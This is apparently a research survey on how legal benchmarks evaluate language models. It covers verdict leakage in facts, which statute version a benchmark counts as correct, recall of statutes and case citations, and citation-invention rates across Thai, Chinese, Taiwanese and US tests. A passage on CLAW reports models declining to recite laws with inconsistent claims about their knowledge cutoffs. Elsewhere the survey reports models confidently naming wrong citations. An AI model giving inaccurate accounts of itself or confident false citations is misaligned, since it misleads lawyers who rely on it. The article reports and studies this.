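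Such an account can give away the answer through its wording or its choice of facts. If the judge writes that the claimant "failed to establish" something, or that the tribunal did not accept a witness's evidence, the reader can guess who lost. The account of the lump-sum case mentions that the woman left no husband, children or living parents, who are exactly the people listed in section 77 quater. Her sister, telling the story to a lawyer for the first time, might have talked about the years of contributions instead. This hint is limited, because the same relatives matter under general inheritance law, so the facts do not reveal which law applies.

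This problem is familiar from research on predicting court decisions. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to do so. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), they found that many of the papers "predicted" the verdict from a text that already contained it. Removing the verdict helps but may not be enough. In 2021 Medvedeva and others found that models trained on documents that existed before the European Court of Human Rights had ruled made worse predictions than models trained on summaries of finished judgments.

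Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, checked whether the input text itself revealed the outcome. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. For each claim, a program had to predict a win, a loss or some other outcome from a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries and had been instructed to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two legally trained annotators found hints of it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, about a quarter. All but one of the standard classifiers (programs that learn to sort text into categories) did better on these claims than on the rest.

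The best classifier used three-word phrases. The researchers then had DeepSeek pick out the phrases that seemed to reveal the result, and it flagged 200 of 5,000. The scores below are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each outcome, then averages across the three outcomes.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Classifier with all phrases | 62.3 |
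| Classifier with only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained with all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Trained without the 200 | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students given the same summaries | About 51 |

The classifier beat the PhD students using only the flagged phrases, but removing those phrases and retraining it lowered its score by less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments are still usable if researchers audit them for leaks. That is reasonable, but the drop may also have been small because the remaining text contains subtler hints that nobody flagged.

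The list of phrases is also unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate who checked 30 of them agreed with each other on 73%, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common type of wage claim and may have little to do with who won.

These classifiers were also trained on 32,030 labelled claims, so they had many chances to learn the tribunal's usual wording. A language model given one case at a time has fewer chances to do so, although it can still understand a phrase like "failed to establish". DeepSeek scored only 47 on the same task without any training examples.

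One argument for using court-written facts is that the question may have no answer without them. Papers filed before a hearing may lack facts that the court later relied on, and Watson and colleagues accept that this could account for part of the drop in the 2021 study. Their own human results also support this argument, because employment law specialists often could not tell who would win from the summaries, which averaged about 80 tokens.

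This reply is convincing for a test of legal reasoning but not of forecasting. A forecast has to use what people knew before the decision, while a law exam can state the facts as settled and test only what follows from them. It is fair to tell the model that an employer sent a worker home without a hearing, but not that the employer dismissed the worker unfairly, since that is the legal conclusion. The line between fact and legal conclusion can be hard to draw. For example, "choked on food" is a fact about an insured person's death, while "died of an external cause" may already decide the case.

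The Thai checks compare the record with the ruling, so they can pass a set of facts that matches the ruling but gives away the answer. A better safeguard would be to have lawyers flag the items that leak the answer, then to report scores on those items separately, as Watson and colleagues did.

Leakage of the verdict through the wording of the facts should distort comparisons between conditions less than it distorts the scores, because the model gets the same facts with or without the statute. It could still make the statute look less useful than it is, because a model that can guess the verdict from the wording without the statute has less room to improve when given it.

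Other sources of facts avoid the problem but create new ones. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) includes a version of the task that gives the model the evidence each party submitted instead of the facts the court found. The model then has to work out the facts as well as apply the law, so it is harder to tell why an answer is wrong.

In *TUSI*, Karimi, Safayani and Basiri (2026) used 1,999 questions that clients had put to lawyers in Iran. They point out that questions taken from court decisions tend to share vocabulary with the precedents those decisions cite, because judges restate the rules they are applying. This makes the right source easier to find than from a client's own description, which matters most in the search condition. However, a consultation has no court ruling to serve as the reference answer.

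### Where the method strains

Even with perfect facts, some judgments do not yield a single correct answer. The clearest example is a case with a dissent, an opinion written by a judge who disagreed with the majority. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights can attach such opinions, but Raina and colleagues use the Court's own assessment as the reference answer, so a model that reasons as the dissenting judge did would get the verdict wrong. Partly for reasons like this, Raina and colleagues treat the quality of the reasoning as more important than agreement with the outcome. The NitiBench+ record has no field for a separate opinion. Adding one would let researchers check whether models fail more often where judges disagreed.

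Appeals create another difficulty, because one judgment may report what several bodies decided. *Vichara* (2026), a system for predicting Indian appeals, first splits the judgment into "decision points" and records which authority decided each one. This helps separate an earlier court's view from the present court's. A later reversal is harder to handle. If researchers had built a benchmark from Labour Court judgments, the reference answer in the lump-sum case would have been that the sister could have the money. LEGIT uses district court judgments, which the losing side can generally appeal, so higher courts may have overturned some of the decisions behind its reference answers.

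A court may also have several sufficient grounds for a decision and use only one. The insurer in the Korean example wins if the death was not sudden, not fortuitous or not external. If the court stops after finding that the death was not external, its judgment contains no conclusion on the other two. A model that rejects the claim on another good ground gets the order right but misses the issue in the tree. The trees also consist of the parties' arguments, so a model gets no credit for finding a better one.

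Sometimes the judge never states a rule that the decision depends on. In the lump-sum case, the Thai Supreme Court had to read the list of heirs as closed. A model that explains why it should be closed may give a fuller argument than the reference answer. Jing and colleagues try to fill such gaps by adding "common sense" as a fifth part of IRAC and having a model supply the missing assumptions. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, but the assumptions come from the model and may not be the court's.

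Judges also rely on law that they do not cite, because every lawyer involved already knows it. The gold provisions are therefore only those the court chose to mention, and a longer list could be equally correct. In the lump-sum case, a careful answer might cite the inheritance provisions of the Civil and Commercial Code to explain why they do not apply. The Thai scoring program would count that citation as a mistake, since those provisions are neither gold nor background in the record.

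Citations to case law are especially hard to grade because many cases can support the same rule. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers cited for a single rule about debtors who transfer property to keep it from their creditors, but each judgment cited only one or two of them. A model could cite any of the others and still be right about the law, so the researchers did not grade any citations in LEGIT.

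## Which version of the statute counts as correct

Even a reference answer copied word for word from a judgment can become wrong if Parliament later changes the law the judge applied. In the lump-sum case, Parliament did so the following year.

The sister's claim failed in 2014 because of a list of heirs that applied until October 2015. Section 77 quater now has an extra paragraph for cases like hers, in which nobody on the list is alive. The lump sum then goes to full brothers and sisters ahead of half-siblings and grandparents, so on the same facts today the sister would have the first claim.

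A model that answers yes based on the current section has applied that text correctly, but a grader using the 2014 judgment will mark it wrong. The fair text for this question is the wording in force on the date the court decided the case.

### How much of the law has changed

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how often the law cited in a court decision has since changed. For 156,650 Thai court decisions, the oldest from 1935, they compared each cited section as it stood on the decision date with its text on 1 September 2026. At least one cited section had changed in 79,394 of the decisions (50.7%).

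| Court | Decisions | Some cited law amended (%) | Some cited law repealed (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 56.1 | 11.0 | 67.1 |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 2.7 | 59.8 | 62.4 |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 42.6 |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 19.3 | 3.9 | 23.3 |

(A decision that cites both amended and repealed law counts only as repealed.)

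These figures don't show how many cases would come out differently today. They count a decision if even one section it cites has changed, including when the new wording leaves the rule the same. In NitiBench+ itself, 71% of the cases cite some law that has changed, but 65% of the individual citations still match the current text.

Using only recent cases helps keep citations current, but it leaves fewer questions. The tax part of NitiBench, the same group's earlier benchmark, was limited to rulings from after 2021 that matched the latest Revenue Code. None of its citations had gone out of date two years later, but the restriction left only 50 questions. The larger part had 3,729 questions based on the 2024 text of the Civil and Commercial Code, and 2.3% of its citations were already out of date, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality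 law changed in 2025.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, at least some reference answers cite statutes. Only 10 give a date for every question, and nine record which version of the statute the answer relies on. The researchers conclude that none of the 53 grades a model on which version it uses.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because two benchmarks on their own list do something close to it. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which version of a Chinese statute applied on a given date. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives credit only if a model names both the right provision and the right version. But neither grades a full written answer to a legal question, so the gap does exist among benchmarks that grade such answers.

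### The old text against the current text

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of using the wrong version by running 13 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) on all 1,670 cases. Each model received the question, the decision date and the sections the court had relied on. The first run used the wording in force at the decision date, and the second used the current wording. Repealed sections have no current wording, so they were missing from the prompts in the second run.

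The table shows how many points out of 10 the models lost with the current text, and how often their verdict matched the court's.

| What happened to the cited law | Cases | Points lost with current text | Verdict matches, current text (%) | Verdict matches, text in force (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 53.9 | 58.4 |

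The unchanged cases are a control. The models read identical text in both runs, and their scores barely moved.

The amended cases fall into two groups. In 428 of them, the amendment changed the rule that decided the question, and using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. In the other 331, only the wording had changed, and the score did not fall. It is not entirely clear who labelled the amendments, because the researchers write in one place that they did it by hand and in another that "the judge" did. But the two groups would be unlikely to differ this much if the labels were mostly arbitrary.

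The loss of 0.79 on repealed law is a different kind of result because it measures the effect of missing text, as the prompt contained nothing in place of the old section.

In most cases the wrong text affected the reasoning more than the verdict, which it usually left unchanged, so the lump-sum case is an extreme example. Among answers that agreed with the court, the average score on repealed law was 4.83 with the text in force and 3.88 without it. A benchmark that grades only the verdict would not measure most of this effect.

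The losses are modest compared with the benefit of having any statute at all, which the researchers put at 0.8 to 2.4 points. They also vary by model. Muse Glimmer, the best of the 13 models, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while OpenThaiGPT, one of the weakest, lost 0.09 and 0.48. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that strong models lose more because they base their answers on the text they are given. If so, a benchmark that supplies current text to old cases understates the gap between strong and weak models.

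### Why a check on section numbers misses the error

Two of the cases under amended sections show the problem. One is a 2014 divorce case about whether two plots of land were marital property to be divided in half. Section 1533 of the Civil and Commercial Code used to divide such property equally between "the man and the woman". Since 2025 it has referred to the spouses instead, but the answer in this case is the same under either version.

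The other case is a bankruptcy from 1996. Section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act protects people who acquired rights in good faith and for value before the bankruptcy petition. The original text protected them against "the two preceding sections", which are 114 and 115. An amendment in 1999 replaced those words with "Section 115". The court had revoked a sale under section 114, so only the original text covers the buyer.

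Both amendments changed only a few words. A model that reads the current text will cite section 1533 in the divorce case and section 116 in the bankruptcy case, as the court did. A program that compares section numbers gives full credit for both, although the model has applied a different rule from the court's in the bankruptcy case.

Where the amendment had changed the rule, citation F1, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.04 when models were given the current text. Repealed law is easier to detect with this score, because a model can't copy a reference to a section that is missing from its prompt. Over all 1,670 cases, citation F1 fell by between 0.05 and 0.14, depending on the model, and most of that drop must come from repealed sections.

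A program can't use length to identify the amendments that lower scores either, so someone has to read each amendment and decide whether it matters to the question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the old and new texts by the three-character sequences they share. Changes of wording barely lowered scores, even when they were long. Changes to the rule lowered them by 0.21 points when the edit was smaller than the median and by 0.54 when it was larger.

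### What can go wrong in each condition

In the supplied-text condition, the researcher chooses the version of the statute, so a wrong choice affects every model. In the other two conditions, the model or its search tool can also select the wrong version.

A closed-book model may remember a section perfectly, but in a version that doesn't apply to the case. Thai drug cases are an extreme example. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases in NitiBench+, the court applied law that has since been repealed, so knowing the current code helps little and may mislead the model.

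Li and colleagues tested this kind of memory directly by giving models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asking which version was then in force. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, had the best result, 60.6% on 452 questions. It scored 92.9% when it only had to say whether a stated version was in force on a stated date. Recognising the right version is evidently much easier than producing it. Format may explain some of the gap, since a common error of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was to leave out the label that identifies the version.

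In the search condition, a model may not find the law the court applied if the index, the collection of texts that the tool searches, contains only current law. Such an index has the new wording of amended sections and no repealed sections. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the same 13 models first a current index and then one that the test software filtered by decision date. With the filtered index, the search found 48% of the court's sections, up from 40%, and scores rose by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. Muse Glimmer, which searched about 16 times per case, gained 1.51 points on repealed law, but models that rarely searched gained nothing.

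### Which date matters

Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a court generally applies the law in force at the time of the events, with some exceptions. Filtering by decision date instead assumes that the court applies the law in force on the day it rules.

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, TALD-Bench, around the fact that a judgment's date doesn't determine which statute applies. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after the Civil Code had replaced several older statutes in 2021. They selected the cases so that the courts applied the Civil Code in half of them and the older statutes in the other half. A 2023 judgment about a guarantee given in 2016, for example, may depend on the old law. A search tool that filtered by judgment date would return the Civil Code every time and be wrong for half the set.

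The models had much the same bias. Each received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the applicable provisions. The score was the number of provisions the model named in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court named. All nine models scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code where an earlier statute applied.

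Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause of the bias toward the new law. The models correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from at least 88% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about when the new Code applies to earlier events. A short reminder to consider the timing of events and retroactivity, with no rule for choosing a version, raised GPT-5.4's old-law score from 0.24 to 0.42 at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 0.02 to 0.10. The equal split between old-law and new-law cases makes the bias look more serious than it would be in a court where most disputes fall under the new law, but it would still matter to a lawyer with an old-law case.

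Jung and colleagues found a similar bias in Korea with a test that relies less on the model's recall. Their prompt summarises a judgment and describes a change in the law. The model then chooses from four options for the dates of the act and the trial that would lead to the court's conclusion. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort was right on 60% of cases decided under the new rule and 5% of those decided under the old one, well below chance. With more reasoning, the gap narrowed, and the scores were 75% and 43%. The set has only 100 questions, of which eight concern amended statutes. Another 48 concern precedents that a court later reversed, and storing old versions of statutes does not capture those changes.

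The version of the main section in force on the right date may still give the wrong answer if a transitional provision applies. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied which Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized. New revenue limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Checking a company only against the limits in force in March 2017 could therefore misclassify it. Bae wrote the rules as a computer program and compared its results with what companies had disclosed. For 2015 to 2017, adding the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

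This affects NitiBench+ too, because it stores each section as it stood on the decision date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues acknowledge that courts apply the law in force when the facts occurred, and report that few of their citations are to laws repealed by the time of the decision. If a section was amended between the events and the decision, the stored wording could be wrong, and the error would be harder to notice because the section still exists.

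A fair question must at least include a date. Without one, readers will naturally assume it is about today's law, and the right answer to the sister's claim is then "yes". The decision date is enough if the law did not change during the dispute. Otherwise, the facts must also include when the relevant events happened, and the reference answer must record which version of the statute the court applied.

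Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that a benchmark should store the old and current texts side by side and release the full collection of dated statutes, so that others can check the results. Their own release includes both versions of the gold provisions for the 498 public cases, which is enough to repeat the supplied-text experiment on those cases. But it omits the full statute collection and the search tool, so nobody else can repeat the search experiment.

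## Recalling the law from memory

In the closed-book condition, a model's citations are the most direct evidence of what law it retained from training. A citation can show four things, and each needs its own test.

| What a citation can show | How to test it | In the lump-sum case |
|---|---|---|
| The provision exists | Look it up in the statute book | The Social Security Act has a section 77 quater |
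| The model remembers its wording | Ask the model to recite it | The model lists children, spouse and parents, and nobody else |
| The provision governs this case | Compare it with the gold provisions | The model cites section 77 quater and not inheritance law |
| The model knows when it does not know | Let it decline, and see when it does | The model admits that it is unsure what happens when no listed heir is alive |

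A model that passes one of these tests can still fail the next. In *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, for article 48 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law. That article allows foreigners with permanent residence to live and work in China. The model instead produced a rule about people stranded by natural disasters, equipment failures and traffic accidents. No version of the law contains that rule.

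Another model might recite Thai inheritance law perfectly and then apply it to the lump sum, as the Labour Court did. A third might correctly name section 77 quater and then, in its next answer, name a nonexistent section just as confidently.

### Reciting a statute

To test recall, Xu and colleagues divided all 306 Chinese national statutes, in 424 versions, into 64,849 entries. The entries go down to numbered items within a paragraph, because Chinese judgments cite the law that precisely. In one task, the model gets the text of an entry, with the name and version of the law, and must give the entry's number. In the other, it gets the number and must recite the text.

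The first task has three scores, one for giving the right article, one for the right article and paragraph, and one for the right article, paragraph and item. Ten general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 took the test. Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, did best on articles with 58.8%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 (56.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (55.8%). Qwen-2.5-Max came fourth with 24.1%. On average, models gave the right paragraph about a third as often as the right article.

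To test recitation, the researchers compared each model's text with the real text using measures including BLEU and BERTScore. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two texts share, and BERTScore estimates how close they are in meaning. Both normally run from 0 to 1. Doubao led again, with 0.45 on BLEU and 0.81 on BERTScore, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.02 and 0.59. Xu and colleagues infer that GPT-4o remembered the gist and paraphrased it. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because unrelated sentences can also get a fairly high BERTScore.

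Even Doubao's recitations were far from reliable. The researchers report that it got roughly one character in eleven wrong. That is hard to reconcile with another of their results, that little more than half of the text matched in sequence.

Small errors in wording can matter in law. One paragraph of the Patent Law leaves the "procedures, time limits" and similar details of a confidentiality review to rules made by the State Council, China's cabinet. DeepSeek-R1 replaced "procedures, time limits" with "specific measures". It also added sentences from neighbouring articles and sometimes gave the text of an older version of the law.

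Some models declined to answer. OpenAI's o1, the weakest at giving article numbers, often replied that it could not provide the answer. DeepSeek-R1's stated reasons for declining suggest that a refusal is not a reliable sign that a model can't recall a law. It refused to recite a law from April 2024 because, it said, its knowledge ended in July 2024, after the law was passed. For a law from December 2023, it said that its knowledge ended in October 2023.

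### Does better recall mean better analysis?

The other part of CLAW has 254 questions from guiding cases, which China's Supreme People's Court publishes so that other courts apply the law consistently. The model gets the facts, the court's ruling and a question about the main point in dispute, so it has to explain the ruling rather than predict it. A language model then grades the explanation out of 100.

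Models that recalled more law generally got better ratings. The correlation was 0.61 for recall of articles and 0.70 for recall of paragraphs, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With only ten models, though, the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the interval around 0.61 includes zero. It is also possible that models that are stronger overall do better on both tests, without one ability helping the other.

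Models that recited the law well did not always analyse cases well. Doubao, the best at reciting, came seventh in case analysis with 71.5, while GPT-4.1, among the worst at reciting, came fourth with 78.5. The case questions require a model to work out which provision matters, and memorising the text is not enough for that.

### Recovering the cases a court cited

A closed-book test of American law largely tests memory of earlier decisions. For *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) built 23,646 items from 1,000 US court opinions of the past decade. In two of the five tasks, the model must recover an opinion's citations from a short question posed by an imaginary lawyer. The second of these tasks also provides a few of the citations.

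In one example, a lawyer in New Jersey represents a passenger in a car that the police searched without a warrant, and asks which cases to cite. The reference answer is more than a dozen citations from the original opinion, such as "203 N.J. 328", which gives the volume, the series of reports and the page. The score here is citation F1 for cases, multiplied by 100.

None of the 21 models reached 7. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at both tasks, scoring 6.80 and 6.35. Size helped a little. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 on the first task, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 1.47. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored 3.77.

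Poor memory only partly explains the low scores. A question of 60 to 100 words cannot convey every issue in an opinion, and other real cases may support the same argument. In most cases the models were also limited to 400 tokens per answer, which left little room for a long list. A good New Jersey lawyer without access to a library would probably score badly too.

All 21 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama with one and three billion parameters. The scores are therefore poor evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can recall.

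### What counts as a misleading answer

Chen and colleagues also measured whether models admit defeat when they fail. They define the misleading answer rate as follows:

misleading answer rate = low-scoring answers that name a specific citation or case ÷ all low-scoring answers

A low score is 40 or less out of 100. The rate covers the two recovery tasks and a third task, in which the model must identify the case behind an anonymised story. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini.

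An answer can count as misleading even if every case it cites is real, so the 94% figure does not measure how many citations were invented. Suppose a court cited twelve cases and a model names six real ones, three of them from the court's list. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25 and the score is 33, so the answer counts as misleading, though the other three cases may also be good law. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into invented, garbled, real but irrelevant, and real and possibly relevant. They give no counts, so the share of invented citations is unknown.

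In a separate experiment, the researchers told three open-weight models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The misleading answer rate on the recovery tasks fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. Some models can therefore withhold answers when told not to guess. But almost no answers were correct with or without the instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether the models are more likely to withhold wrong citations than correct ones.

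Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, but the scores support this less than they seem to. In the task on altered citations, a model that claims an error and gets the correction wrong earns 40 points out of 100, even if the citation was correct. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, barely more than they would get by always claiming an error. A model also earns 40 for naming the wrong case in the anonymised-story task, where 18 models scored between 34 and 44.

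Models scored higher, between 67 and 96, when asked whether a named case supports a legal point. In the published example of that task, however, the right case appears in the prompt before the question about the wrong one.

### Real provisions that do not apply

Taiwan's law is mainly statutory, so tests there are more like the Thai ones. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) collects 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official exams held between 2020 and 2024. Two research assistants labelled each question with the law it tests, so the results can show which laws a model doesn't know well.

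Claude Sonnet 4.5 again did best, with 81.0% correct overall. It scored 89.4% on constitutional law and 78.1% on administrative law, which has far more statutes and changes more often. There were 290 questions that all 13 models got wrong, spread over 149 laws, many of them obscure, such as the act that sets up the National Palace Museum.

All the models failed one question about a well-known law, the Civil Code. A widowed parent gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving 3 million. Under Article 1173, the money for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, but the money for studying does not. The shop money is therefore added to the estate, which makes 4.5 million to divide, and the son who studied abroad receives 2.25 million. Eleven models answered 1.5 million, which is what he would get if neither gift counted,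 or if both did. They may have known the general rule of equal shares but missed the special rule on advances.

These questions offer four answers and do not require a citation. In a separate part of the benchmark, the model reads the facts of a criminal case and must list the provisions that apply. A program then compares the model's list with the judgment. This part has 535 cases, five for each of 107 types of crime. The table divides the models' citations into three groups.

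| Model | Correct (%) | Does not exist (%) | Exists but does not apply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Taiwan 8B | 9.9 | 15.1 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 24.1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 15.5 | 81.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 9.9 | 89.8 |

The open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b invented the fewest provisions of the models tested, but it was almost never right. It would have ranked first if the models had been judged only on whether their citations were real.

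Strict matching may be partly responsible for the very low accuracy figures. The program reads citations down to the paragraph and item, and it is unclear whether a citation with the right article but the wrong paragraph gets any credit. The small Llama model was trained on Taiwanese text, and Chen and colleagues attribute its lead to memorised judgments.

### How often models invent Thai sections

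The newest figures come from Akarajaradwong and colleagues, who checked every section that 33 models cited from memory on the 500 secret NitiBench+ cases. They count a citation as invented if the law is not in Thailand's statute book or has no such section. They leave out references without a section number and those they cannot verify with their database, such as some ministerial regulations.

The table shows a selection of their results as of November 2026.

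| Model | Invented citations, closed-book |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

The best models now almost never invent statute citations, at least in Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 cited about twelve sections per case, so it did not avoid inventing citations by citing very little. The weaker models mostly invented whole laws. Of the 19,815 invented citations from all 33 models, 16,209 were to laws that do not exist, and most of those came from the two Nemotron models in the table.

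The result depends on having a complete list of real provisions. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) shows this by keeping the models' answers fixed and changing only the database used to check them. The measured rate of invention changes with the database's coverage, so the paper rejects such rates for ranking systems. This is a serious objection to databases built from citations in court decisions, which contain only the law that some court has cited. It is weaker against the Thai check, which uses the statute book and leaves out doubtful cases. Gaps in coverage are unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 53%, but a difference between 0% and 0.2% may not be real.

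### Why the results do not conflict

In one test, the score was below 7 out of 100, while in another, none of the 6,157 citations was invented. The results differ partly because the models are about a year apart and partly because the tasks were very different.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Best result | Models from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAW | The article number of a given text | 58.8% | 2024 to early 2025 |
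| LegalCiteBench | The cases that one US opinion cited | 6.8 out of 100 | 2025 or earlier |
| TW-LegalBench, criminal cases | The provisions that the court applied | 9.9% | 2024 to 2025 |
| NitiBench+, invention check | Any section that exists | No inventions | Mostly 2026 |

Naming a real section is much easier than naming the exact cases that a court cited. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code numbers its sections from 1 to 1755, so a model that knows the name of the code can pick almost any number in that range and name a real section. An American citation has to give the page where a decision begins, and most pages in a volume are not the start of one. An accurate American citation still gets no credit in LegalCiteBench if the judge relied on a different case.

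The same model can invent citations at very different rates on different tests. Nemotron 3 Nano invented 18.7% of its citations in Taiwanese criminal cases and 44.3% in Thai cases from 17 fields of law. The citations were also checked differently in the two tests, so the gap does not measure the model's knowledge of the two legal systems.

None of these benchmarks tests old and new models on the same question with both grading methods, so we cannot tell how much of the contrast comes from better models and how much from an easier test. The leading models of late 2026 might do far better on LegalCiteBench, or they might still struggle to guess which cases a particular judge chose.

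The Thai results also show that models can cite sections that exist but are not relevant to the case. From memory, the large providers' models had a citation F1 of between 0.26 and 0.60 against the court's sections, even though the best of them invented almost no sections. Some of the shortfall comes from citing too much. Claude Fable 5.1 cited twelve sections per case, about twice as many as the benchmark's records list. Some of the extra sections may be legally sound, but others are real sections that do not decide the case.

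The Thai test also cannot show whether a model can identify when its recall of the law is unreliable, because the test gives models no approved way to leave out a citation when they are uncertain.

Real but irrelevant citations are also harder to catch than invented ones. A lawyer can check in seconds whether a section exists, but has to read it and compare it with the facts to see that it does not apply. Relying on another model for this check is risky. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted between 40% and 63% of citations to an authority that discussed the right topic but made a different point.

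## The same cases with and without the statute

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested each of 33 models on the same 500 secret cases in the closed-book, search and supplied-text conditions, using the text in force throughout. The scores below are from the leaderboard on 13 November 2026 and are out of 10 on the Thai Bar Council's scale.

### The gain from search and the remaining gap

Two subtractions summarise the three scores:

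gain from search = search score − closed-book score

remaining gap = supplied-text score − search score

The gain is how much the search tool raises the model's score above what it gets from memory. The gap is how much further the score would rise if the model were given the court's sections instead of having to find them. The gain and the gap add up to the total benefit of having the law. No search tool could recover the points between the supplied-text score and 10.

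| | Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Muse Glimmer 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score | 7.40 | 3.79 | 3.35 |
| Search score | 7.78 | 6.39 | 4.93 |
| Supplied-text score | 8.04 | 6.38 | 5.83 |
| Gain from search | 7.78 − 7.40 = 0.38 | 6.39 − 3.79 = 2.60 | 4.93 − 3.35 = 1.58 |
| Remaining gap | 8.04 − 7.78 = 0.26 | 6.38 − 6.39 = −0.01 | 5.83 − 4.93 = 0.90 |
| Still lost with the law supplied | 1.96 | 3.62 | 4.17 |

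(The leaderboard gives Muse Glimmer's gap as 0.89, presumably because it subtracts before rounding.)

Of the 33 models, Claude Fable 5.1 has the best search score and one of the smallest gains. The gain is small because the model could already recall most of the law it needed without searching, not because it searches badly.

When they answer from memory, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Glimmer score less than half a point apart. With the search tool, DeepSeek leads by 1.46 points, although the two search about equally often (17.9 and 15.8 times per case). When both receive the court's sections, the lead shrinks to 0.55. Most of DeepSeek's advantage with the tool therefore comes from finding the law and choosing what to use, and a smaller part from applying it better.

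The same arithmetic can show what changed between two versions of a model. The older DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 3.92 from memory, slightly better than its successor, and 6.19 with the sections supplied, only slightly worse. But it gained 1.79 points from search, while the newer version gained 2.60, so the largest improvement was in using the search tool.

Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the condition. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores a full point higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from memory and 0.29 higher with the court's sections, but 0.42 lower with search. DeepSeek's answers in the search condition cost about 2 cents per case, against 20 cents for Sonnet's.

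Very small differences in score mean little. Thirteen of the open-weight models answered every case in the full benchmark three times, and the standard deviation between those runs was at most 0.09 points. Most of the other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered each leaderboard case only once. The Claude models ran without extended thinking, so their scores may understate what they can do.

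### Who gains from a search tool

Twenty-seven of the 33 models gained from search, by between 0.21 and 2.60 points. Six lost between 0.08 and 0.31. (One passage of the paper puts the number of gainers at 22, but its full table shows 27.)

Among the open-weight models, those that searched most tended to gain most. The five that searched more than 15 times per case gained between 1.58 and 2.60 points, while Gemma 4 26B, which searched 1.2 times, gained 0.24. The proprietary models show no such pattern. Gemini 4 Hydrogen searched 45.5 times per case and gained 0.90 points, while Gemini 4 Argon searched 7.6 times and gained 1.37. The two proprietary models that gained most had the lowest scores from memory apart from Claude Haiku 5.5.

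All six models that lost points are open-weight, and five have only eight billion parameters. Four never called the tool, and Typhoon-S called it in about a third of cases. Only Pathumma used it regularly, 2.8 times per case, but it still lost 0.25 points, which suggests that it could not use what it found.

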